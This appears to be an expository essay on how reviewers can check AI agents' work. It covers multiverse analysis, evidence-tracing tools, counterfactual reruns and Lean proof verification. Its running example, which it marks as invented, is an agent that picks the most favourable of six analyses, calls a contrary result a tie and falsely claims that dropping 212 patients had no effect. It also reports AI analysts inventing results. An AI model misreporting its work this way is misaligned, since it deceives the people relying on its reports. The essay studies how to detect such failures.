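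The table shows invented results for the six versions of the overnight analysis. The versions differ in the scoring rule and in which patient facts the agent gave both predictors. "Severity" is how ill a patient was at the start.

| Gain of the new predictor | Order | Scoring rule | Facts given to both predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.1 | 6, reported | New | Age, weight |
| +3.8 | 5 | New | Age |
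| +0.6 | 3 | New | Age, weight, severity |
| +0.2 | 2 | New | Age, severity |
| −0.3 | 1 | First | Age, severity |
| −2.5 | 4, abandoned | New | Severity |

A pharmacologist who sees only the +4.1 result might reasonably approve the analysis for publication. All six results together don't support the claim "the new predictor beats the old one" as written. The new predictor has a clear lead only when neither predictor accounts for how ill the patients were, and adding severity to the reported version cuts the gain from 4.1 to 0.6. Doctors who prescribe the drug already know how ill their patients are, so the new predictor may mostly be an indirect measure of severity. The pharmacologist should probably send the analysis back.

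The front page had mentioned only one version in which the old predictor was ahead, because the agent had called the −0.3 a tie.

Four of the six versions in the table favour the new predictor and the median gain is +0.4, but neither number is enough to decide whether the new predictor is better. If the pharmacologist wanted a predictor for use before anyone has examined the patient, the versions that include severity would be irrelevant and the two large gains would be the results to consider. If the −2.5 came from a bug, that version should be dropped, but only after checking that none of the others has the same bug.

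The agent also left most of the multiverse untested. Two scoring rules, two ways of treating blank fields and five sets of facts make 20 combinations, and the agent's six versions cover only six of them. All six leave out the 212 patients, so they can't show the effect of dropping those patients. The rerun quoted on the front page, with the blanks filled in, is a seventh combination.

AI agents have made it affordable to fill in the rest. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that this takes hours of agent time and costs tens of dollars per paper. Its agents reran ten management studies in 1,755 ways. Some conclusions held in every version that passed a validity check, and others depended on single choices that the papers didn't discuss.

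Gao and Xiao did the same for 324 finance papers. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of the defensible versions kept the direction, and 25% kept both the direction and statistical significance at the 10% level. In 16% of these papers, whether the claim held up depended on a single choice.

These figures probably make the papers look weaker than they are. Gao and Xiao's agents usually had to rebuild the data, and reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. When the agents found the authors' own data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18. A reviewer of an agent's run has the same advantage, because the data and scripts are already at hand. Gao and Xiao also warn that a sound study's result need not hold in every version of the analysis, since some options add noise or change what the estimate measures.

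### Why the agent's six versions are not a random sample

The agent chose each of the six versions after seeing the earlier results, and then chose which one to report, so the six results aren't independent. Suppose the two predictors are equally good and each version's gain is a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of six independent versions would then show a gain of about 2.5 points on average, and there is a 98% chance that at least one version would show the new predictor ahead. Versions that use the same patients aren't independent, so the actual bias would be smaller, but it would still favour the new predictor.

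Miao and colleagues observed both kinds of choice. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when the agents picked a final model. Agents with opposite beliefs about immigration still reached opposite conclusions after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real connection.

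Checking each reported analysis separately would not have revealed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined.

The pharmacologist's agent wasn't assigned a belief, and an ordinary request may bias it less than an assigned belief would. In about 5,000 runs, Bertran and colleagues found that describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect compared with telling the agent to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents encouraged to look for a positive result. The request "Test whether the new predictor beats the old one" falls somewhere between those two instructions.

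Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with analyses that many other agents produce from the same data. Their *m-value* is the chance that such an analysis would be at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

If three of 200 analyses by other agents produced gains of 4.1 or more, the m-value of the reported gain would be 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. That would make the gain unusual but not necessarily wrong, since the best-justified analysis can also be unusual. If the comparison set were the agent's own six versions instead, the m-value would be 2 × 1/6 = 0.33, the lowest value any of six different results can have. The m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison set and what instructions they receive.

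### Whether seeing alternatives changes a reviewer's mind

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person estimated the answer to a research question, looked at what they believed was an AI's analysis, and estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For another they saw three or nine alternative analyses side by side.

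The main measure was how far people moved towards the extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (extreme result − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees +4 and ends at +3 has given the result a weight of 0.75. Seeing alternatives lowered the weight by about 0.28. With alternatives, people also took over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding.

Only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or variable when asked what they would try next. This is a good reason to show reviewers alternatives instead of expecting them to think of their own, although experts would probably think of more than the 48 did.

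The study's design favoured showing several paths, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. The set of three always included the median, and ending up closer to the median counted as success. Experts had built the alternatives in advance, so the results don't show what happens when an agent selects them. The study was also too small to establish whether nine paths work better than three.

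### Redirecting a run and comparing the two paths

A reviewer who finds an abandoned path may want to take it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which lets users of a programming agent go back to any earlier step, give a new instruction, and continue from there. The work before that step stays as it was, and a single graph shows the original and new paths branching from it.

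In one case, an agent built a meal-suggestion web application and chose its colours and style without asking the user. The user went back to the step just before the building began, so that the earlier discussion of features was kept, and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent then asked several questions and built a version the user liked better.

Yan and colleagues also tested how well people read the graphs. Twenty participants answered questions about what an agent had done and where it went wrong. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. But the participants didn't redirect anything, so the study doesn't show whether comparing two paths leads to better verdicts.

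It is hard to tell what caused a result by comparing redirected runs. If the pharmacologist goes back and tells the agent to keep the first scoring rule, the agent may also give the predictors different facts, and the two final gains would then differ for more than one reason. Rerunning the saved script with only the rule changed is a cleaner test of the rule's effect. Redirecting is more useful when the new choice should affect everything after it, as when the hospital's guide shows that a blank field means the patient stopped taking the drug. Continuing once from the same step without a new instruction also helps show how much the agent's results vary by themselves.

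Reviewers can also fool themselves this way. A pharmacologist who keeps redirecting the agent until the new predictor wins is doing what the agent may have done overnight, so the record should include every redirected run.

### Pruning the tree

The finance papers that Gao and Xiao studied had a median of 26 analysis choices each. Even with only two options per choice, that makes 67 million combinations, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning from Del Giudice and Gangestad that a multiverse nobody has curated can become an analytic "black hole". But pruning can also hide the results that matter most. Several rules reduce that risk:

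- Decide what to cut before seeing the results. In Gao and Xiao's procedure, one agent picks the four to eight most important choices and fixes the grid, usually about 200 versions, before any agent runs an alternative. The ForkSCOPE viewer similarly shows how much a choice matters but not which way each option moves the result.
- Cut options because they are invalid, not because they are unwelcome, and keep their results available. Gao and Xiao's agent could reject even a paper's own methods as invalid. Another agent then put those methods back and ran the grid again, which raised the average share of versions that kept the claim from 23% to 26%.
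- Merge two paths only if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did. Balaji and colleagues keep doubtful cases apart, because a wrong merge creates agreement that doesn't exist.
- Rank choices by how much they change the result, not just by how often analysts disagree about them. If 19 of 20 analysts choose the same option, a ranking by disagreement puts that choice near the bottom, even if the remaining option reverses the conclusion.
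- Show the most contrary result in every collapsed group, such as the version in which the old predictor won by 2.5 points, and not just the number of paths.
- Separate paths that crashed from paths that ran and disagreed. The instructions for Atlas tell its agent not to treat a failed experiment as evidence about the hypothesis.

For the overnight run, a pruned view could show three of the six versions: the reported +4.1, the same analysis with severity added (+0.6), and the abandoned −2.5. A note beneath them should state that the other three versions gave results between −0.3 and +3.8, and that 13 of the 20 combinations have never been run.

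## Linking each claim to evidence the reviewer can test

The pruned view of the overnight run puts three results side by side, but the pharmacologist still has to take each one on trust. An interface can back up a claim in three ways. A *citation* names a source that is supposed to support the claim. A *provenance link* leads to the actions and sources that produced the claim. A *test* is a check that the reviewer can run or change, and whose result could count against the claim.

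Suppose the agent's report includes the sentence "Removing the 212 incomplete records did not affect the comparison." The table shows what the pharmacologist could find out about this claim. The whole example is invented.

| Kind of evidence | What the pharmacologist opens | What they can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A textbook chapter on missing data | Dropping incomplete records is safe only if the blanks have nothing to do with how patients fare. |
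| Provenance link | The command that removed the records, and the steps around it | The agent never compared the 212 patients with the others, so no check stands behind the sentence. |
| Test | A button that reruns the final scoring with the 212 patients restored | The gain falls from 4.1 points to 1.2. |

Only the test shows that the sentence is false, but it doesn't show whether the 212 patients belong in the comparison. That depends on what a blank field means, and to find out, the pharmacologist needs the hospital's guide to its data fields.

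### What citations and provenance links can establish

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out. It describes a 2025 benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Newer systems may do better, but even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't support their claims.

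Reviewers seem willing to look at evidence that is easy to reach. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could click to reveal two evidence passages for each claim. 64% opened both every time, and only three opened none. Checking was their whole task, though, so a busy expert reviewer may open fewer passages.

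A provenance link can expose a number that no command produced. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Such a report can look normal until someone searches the log for the calculation. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help a language model detect flaws, such as selective reporting, in research that AI systems had carried out. The model's verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

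A report can contain wrong claims even if every claim links to evidence. Kosmos, an AI system that works on a research question for up to 12 hours, cites code or a paper for every statement in its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 of these statements with their own analyses and literature searches, without seeing the cited code or papers. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The last figure is rough because, judging from the percentages, the experts checked only 19 such interpretations and supported 11. An expert's analysis can also differ from Kosmos's even when Kosmos's is sound. Still, the lower figure for interpretations makes sense, because a statement that combines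 two sources can claim more than either supports. In the overnight run, "the new predictor picks up something the old one misses" could link to a correct score and a real paper and still be wrong.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a link should record how a source bears on a claim, and that contradictions should stay visible. A list of an agent's actions may show that the agent opened a paper, but not which sentence of the report relies on it.

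### From a web address to a live page

When the evidence is a web page, the URL alone often doesn't lead back to what the agent saw. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It types in a location, applies a student filter, sorts by price and reports an address. An ordinary link to the site may open without these settings, so the user has to recreate them. If the page opens as the agent left it, the user can see at once that the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city.

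The overnight run has a similar weakness. The agent searched a journal database for the old predictor's published accuracy and found nothing. A link to the database might open an empty search box, but the search page as the agent left it might show the reviewer that the search covered only the last five years, even though the predictor is twelve years old.

HANSEL is a tool that restores such pages after a run has finished. It begins by standardising the log, because different agent programs record their work in incompatible formats. It converts each log into a sequence of steps:

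T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

For step i, oᵢ is what the agent observed, rᵢ is its reasoning text, aᵢ is its action (such as a click or a search), and uᵢ is the web address. Consecutive steps at the same address form one page visit.

A language model, GPT-5.4, then reads the user's request, the agent's answer and the standardised log. It picks out the pages the agent relied on and the exact text or settings that matter on each, such as the location and the sort order. Its instructions are to leave out blocked pages, repeated information and abandoned plans.

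Finally, HANSEL opens each chosen page in a working browser window and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices. It marks the relevant text and settings in red. The user can view the pages in a grid or go through them in order, and can change them. In the apartment example, the user corrects the location and keeps the student filter and the sorting. A screenshot would show the same mistake but wouldn't let the user find the right apartment.

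Unlike a screenshot, a live page can change, so the prices and listings a reviewer sees a week later may differ from those the agent saw. An interface should keep a dated copy next to the live version so that the reviewer can tell an agent's mistake from a later change to the page.

### How much of the evidence the tool finds

To see how much of a run matters for checking its answer, two researchers each labelled all 1,177 steps in 96 runs by web agents. This took about 20 hours, and they agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.80 for steps and 0.88 for pages). They counted 297 steps, about 25%, as evidence. Most of the other steps were scrolling, failed attempts, or searches that found nothing useful. The agents made 497 page visits, 211 of which contained evidence.

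Zhang and colleagues then compared HANSEL's choices with these labels. Of the 227 pages HANSEL chose, 182 were evidence (80.2% precision), and it missed another 29 evidence pages (86.3% recall). On the chosen pages, 83.8% of the marked passages and settings were valid. Some of the invalid ones weren't on the page, because the model had treated its own reasoning as page content. Zhang and colleagues had also drawn on the same 96 runs when designing HANSEL, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

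A recall of 86.3% sounds high, but it falls quickly when a verdict needs several pages. Suppose the reviewer needs three, and HANSEL's chance of finding each is independent of whether it finds the others. The chance that all three appear is then

0.863 × 0.863 × 0.863 ≈ 0.64

So at least one needed page is missing in more than a third of such cases. If the verdict depends on five pages, the chance that all of them appear is 48%.

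Misses may well not be independent. If the model misunderstands the agent's answer, it may miss every relevant page in that run and none in the next. In the extreme case, where it always finds all three pages or none, all three appear 86% of the time. But HANSEL instructs the model to give a minimal set of pages, which might instead lead it to drop one page in each of many runs. If it never missed more than one of the three, all three would appear only 59% of the time (1 − 3 × 0.137). The published recall pools the pages from all 96 runs, so it is consistent with any value from 59% to 86%.

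An interface can warn reviewers that its selection of pages may be incomplete, since it can't point to evidence that its model failed to recognise. A line above the pages could read: "3 of 14 visited pages shown. Left out: 5 abandoned searches, 4 blocked pages, 2 repeats. In tests, this selection missed about one evidence page in seven." Clicking a count should open the pages it refers to. The interface could also list the parts of the request, such as "in Detroit" and "cheapest", and mark any that have no supporting page.

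An empty selection can also be informative. One agent, when asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, noted that it was answering from its own knowledge. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, so the user would know to check it elsewhere.

### What happened when people used it

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and source links. They could open the full list of steps in both. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and participants had up to five minutes per task to submit the answer they thought was right.

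| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant's answer was right | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Right answers overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The evidence that HANSEL saves time is fairly convincing, and the saving was about the same when Zhang and colleagues included the wrong answers. With the ordinary interface, people kept switching between the agent's answer and a separate browser, where some repeated the agent's searches one by one. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correctly answered tasks without opening a separate browser.

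The accuracy difference of four answers out of 56 was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but confidence still rose. Some participants used the restored pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted its answer without examining whether those actions were correct. When the agent was wrong, participants using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 trials.

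Highlights sped up checking in two studies, but their effect on people's judgment differed. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages. Among 92 users, accuracy in checking answers rose from 65% to 77% overall and from 60% to 70% for wrong answers, while average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a language model's solutions with or without highlights linking the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights cut the time by nearly 25% but tended to make students believe the answer was right. One possible reason for the difference is that PageGuide sent people to a page the model hadn't written, whereas much of what the students read was the model's own argument.

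All of these tasks were short. The runs the two researchers labelled for HANSEL averaged 12 steps, and each task in its user study had a single right answer. A grid of three pages may suit such tasks, but a claim at the end of 400 steps can depend on a chain of scripts and tables.

### LEDGER: following a claim back through the work

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool for such chains. LEDGER runs alongside a coding agent and turns the session into a graph with three layers:

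- *Trace Records* are the captured messages, commands and outputs. An ordinary program copies and indexes them.
- *Evidence Nodes* are small units of work, such as one command with its result. Artifacts, such as a table or a plot, have their own nodes.
- *Workflow Nodes* group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting the data, running the analysis, or making a claim.

A language model builds the upper two layers and draws the connections, which come in six types: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked by* and *supports*. The pharmacologist could start with the claim "the new predictor leads by 4.1 points" and walk backwards:

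1. The results table *supports* the claim.
2. The final run of the scoring script *produces* the results table.
3. That run *uses* the cleaned table with 1,688 patients.
4. The command that removed 212 records *produces* the cleaned table.

The pharmacologist would look for a *checked by* connection at the cleaned table and find none. This could mean that the agent never checked the table, or that the model building the graph missed the check. LEDGER keeps the original records and a log of how it built the graph, so the reviewer can find out which happened.

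Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data and reported when pollution peaks during the day. Its first script failed because a software package was missing. The graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful second attempt, and the plot and tables supporting the final report.

In the other session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The function finds a short path that visits certain points in order. After it passed its first tests, the agent looked at what should happen if a point doesn't exist, fixed that case and tested again. In its final message, the agent reported one successful test run. The graph showed which tests covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the claim of success covered.

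These examples show that such a graph can contain useful paths, but nobody outside the team used it in a study, so we don't know whether it helps reviewers find more errors. Kim and colleagues also didn't count missing or wrong connections. They acknowledge that the inferred structure can be unstable and suggest rebuilding the graph of the same session several times to see whether the paths stay the same.

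### Evidence that keeps the reviewer on the AI's path

HANSEL and LEDGER both start from the AI's conclusion and collect what led to it. The main objection is that a reviewer can follow every link, confirm that each step happened, and never see a reason to doubt the conclusion.

Applied to the overnight run, for example, HANSEL's rules would discard the version in which the old predictor led by 2.5 points, because the agent abandoned it. The researchers who labelled the 96 runs also didn't count abandoned plans as evidence, so a tool could reach 100% recall on their test and still hide the most important result in the overnight run. LEDGER would keep the abandoned version, but none of its six connection types means "contradicts", so it would have no obvious way to link that version to the claim it undermines. LEDGER could adopt the links for contradiction and invalidation from the scheme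 in Wang and colleagues' survey. Neither HANSEL nor LEDGER can show the hospital's guide, because the agent never opened it.

Giving reviewers access to the open web may not stop them from favoring the AI's conclusion either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from the older model GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, written by the same model, but they did no better, getting 73% right compared with 74% for the others.

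One option is to put contrary evidence next to the claim. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a language model before choosing between two answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but the people who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

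Language models can write a plausible case for almost anything, so contrary evidence from the run is better than a counterargument written on request. For the overnight run, the interface could place the abandoned version, the rule change and the missing check of the 212 patients directly under "+4.1". If a search for contrary evidence finds nothing, the interface should show what was searched.

Another option is to let someone search independently, preferably before seeing the AI's answer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, ten people answered the 48 questions by searching the web without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106, while another two did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that some reviewers do better when they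 search independently and others do worse.

The pharmacologist could apply this with little effort by writing down, before opening the results, which patients to exclude and which scoring rule to use. They could then look into any difference from the agent's choices. A second agent could search for the old predictor's accuracy without seeing the first agent's report, although two similar models may overlook the same things.

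An independent check can also test whether the result would have appeared anyway. *When AI Does Science* (2025) examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology and compared the genes Kosmos had picked with random ones. One gene, CDO1, stood out, but the results for the three hypotheses were mixed. The pharmacologist could shuffle the new predictor's scores among the patients and run the comparison again. If the shuffled scores still beat the old predictor, the comparison is flawed.

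### Rerunning a step with one input changed

The most direct reply is to let the reviewer change something and see what happens. This can produce evidence that the agent never collected. For the overnight run, the front page reports that the old predictor leads by 0.6 points when the agent restores both the 212 patients and the first scoring rule. That single rerun changed two things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Two more reruns would fill in the missing cells:

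| Gain of the new predictor | 212 patients dropped | 212 patients restored |
|---|---|---|
| New scoring rule | +4.1 | +1.2 |
| First scoring rule | +2.9 | −0.6 |

Restoring the patients alone removes 2.9 points, and restoring the rule alone removes 1.2. Restoring both removes 4.7, slightly more than the sum. The pharmacologist now knows to start with the hospital's guide, because the missing patients account for more of the gain than the rule does. Missing data can matter in real analyses too. Balaji and colleagues compared AI analyses that found bias among soccer referees with those that didn't, and the treatment of players without a skin-tone rating was among the more influential choices.

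These reruns repeat a saved script. For reruns of the agent itself, whose results vary anyway, *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo. It restores the agent's surroundings to the moment before a chosen action, replaces that action, and lets the agent continue. It also repeats the original action from the same point and lets the agent continue from there. The effect of the replacement is the difference:

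effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action repeated

Estimating each rate takes several attempts. As *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains, each change leads to a range of outcomes, and a single attempt shows only one of them. Suppose the pharmacologist goes back to the cleaning step, gives the agent the hospital's guide, and gets a gain of 1.5 points. If continuing without the guide produces gains anywhere between 0.5 and 4.3 points, the pharmacologist can tell almost nothing about the guide's effect from that one result.

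The same method can test whether a cited source made any difference. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents that a search agent saw at some step, then replays the run from there. If the agent reaches the same answer along the same path every time, the document probably had little influence. It may still support the claim, but the system shouldn't present it as the reason for the agent's conclusion.

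A rerun is also reliable only if the saved state it starts from is complete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed sequence of decisions instead of a language model, so every restored copy should have behaved like the original. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Saving that as well removed every difference.

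The copies from each state matched exactly, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The final scores also matched in every case, so a reviewer who checked only those scores would have concluded that the restoration worked.

The same fault could occur in the overnight run if the scoring script divides patients into two groups at random. A rerun with a different division might change the gain even if the 212 patients made no difference. The interface should therefore first rerun the analysis unchanged and show that it gets 4.1 again. After reproducing 4.1, it should change one input and display the two results together.

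Reviewers should also be able to choose the inputs themselves. Balaji and colleagues describe "explorable" reports, in which readers can switch an analytic choice within the text and watch the numbers, figures and wording update. This makes testing a claim almost as easy as reading it. But if the agent decides which switches to offer, reviewers can again explore only the alternatives it came up with. So the pharmacologist should also be able to type in a change, such as "leave out patients over 80", and see the exact code the system ran for it.

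## Letting a machine check the steps, and what is left for people to read

Rerunning the overnight script tests one changed input at a time. In mathematics, and for some software, a program can instead check every step of an argument that covers all cases. Nobody then has to read through the whole proof, which critics of the four-color proof thought mathematicians should do. The reviewer still has to read the final claim and decide whether it is the one that was supposed to be proved.

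### What a proof assistant takes over

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematics in a formal language. AI systems mostly use one called Lean. A Lean proof can be any length, but whether to believe its conclusion depends on four other things:

- the *theorem*, which is the claim itself in Lean's language
- the *definitions*, which fix the meaning of every term in the theorem
- the *axioms*, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof
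- the *kernel*, a small program that checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions

Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms. Two concern when things count as equal, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory, plus the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite numbers exist, is too. A reviewer who trusts the axioms and the kernel can skip the proof and read only the theorem and its definitions.

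A formal statement can still be wrong even if it compiles. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, gives a short Lean version of the theorem that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

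Lean would expose this mistake, because it would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that weakens the claim is more dangerous, because Lean could still accept a proof. If the Lean version covered only exponents divisible by 3, an accepted proof would establish only a case that mathematicians settled in the eighteenth century. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

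### Seventeen million lines in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. At ten seconds a line, reading it nonstop would take more than five years.

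The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts maintain and review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities used four criteria from the Xena post, which had appeared eight days before the proof.

| Criterion | How people checked it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is correct. | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib. | A valid proof of the wrong claim |
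| The code compiles. | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. | Missing files and steps that Lean can't process |
| The code proves that statement. | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement. | A different claim under the same name |
| The proof is valid. | Several checkers, by different programmers, went through the exported proof. | A false step that gets past a bug in one checker |

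The Riemann hypothesis takes up two lines in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, they read:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known are zeros. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas every function in Lean has to return something. A number theorist can check all this in minutes. The definition of ζ takes longer to check, but others had already done that. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of these functions and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. So people had written and reviewed the claim before the proof existed.

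The second criterion depended mostly on hardware. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at an earlier proof, 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's own computer quickly ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

The third criterion is needed as well as the first because a reader could open Alpöge's last file, see a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis", and still be misled. Somewhere in the 17 million lines, another definition might have the same name. The community therefore wrote a *challenge file*, which imports only Mathlib and contains the statement with a blank where the proof should go. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the same as the one in the challenge file.

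*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 GB and the exported challenge 0.35 GB. Almost all of the challenge is existing library material, so people had only five statements to read: the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems.

### Why one checker was not enough

A kernel is also software, and AI systems have become good at finding bugs in it. In July 2026, a false disproof of a famous conjecture passed both Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of an independent one because each had a different bug, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which affected the version of Lean that compiled the Riemann proof.

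Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the usual precaution is to run several checkers and hope they don't share a bug. Breitner also oversaw a stronger precaution, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof. The remaining risk is a fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, as con-ron, and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two languages' software is very unlikely to have a fault at the same point.

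This reasoning is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But to exploit that, someone would need a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passes con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and the other checkers.

All of these checkers worked on the exported proof, which is plain data. Compiling Lean code can run programs inside it, and a malicious program could interfere with the check. Using the export was a precaution, since Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

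Sutherland's table of results is also a good model for a review page. Some older copies of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland marked them as "declined", noted that this was not a rejection, and included the newer copy of con-leche that accepted everything in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A page with only green and red marks could not have shown the declined results accurately.

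On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the shorter version after five hours. The five theorems were identical to the originals, so nobody had to review their meaning again.

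### Ten proofs with a private dictionary

Few AI-generated theorems have a statement that experts vetted in advance. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof, and put the statements in separate files to make them easier to check. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured what was left for people to read. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statement files 55.6 KB, or about 0.26% of the material.

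But those files also contain 218 local definitions, which the AI wrote for this release instead of using Mathlib's. The file on the closest vector problem, a question behind some modern encryption, has 40 of them for four theorems, including its own versions of Turing machines and of NP, a standard class of computational problems. A reader has to compare each definition with its usual meaning to know what a theorem means. Two of the ten results needed only three local definitions each, so the difficulty of checking varies a lot.

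The most disputed result concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which states roughly that two groups of a certain kind are the same if particular algebras built from them are the same. The statement file has 223 lines, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's reading for the right person. That person has to be a specialist in these algebras who reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days judging another organisation's claim. Few people meet these requirements, however short the proof is.

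Kallel and El Louadi separate three questions that "verified" tends to combine: whether the derivation is valid, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. Checking the first with a kernel takes almost no effort. OpenAI's records list the review status of the ten proofs as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert had answered the second question before publication, though someone may have done so without recording it.

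Before proof assistants, a person who checked a proof line by line also had to understand its objects, and would probably notice if the statement made no sense. Mechanical checking removes this side benefit and allows claims to arrive much faster. Suppose a certified result costs $2,000 to generate, slightly above the figure OpenAI reported, and a proper reading of its statement takes 20 hours. A company could then produce 500 results for $1 million. If specialists in the relevant fields can spare a total of 400 hours a month, they will need 25 months to read the statements.

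Reading can take less time if the AI uses definitions that experts have already vetted, because a single review can serve many later proofs, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist.

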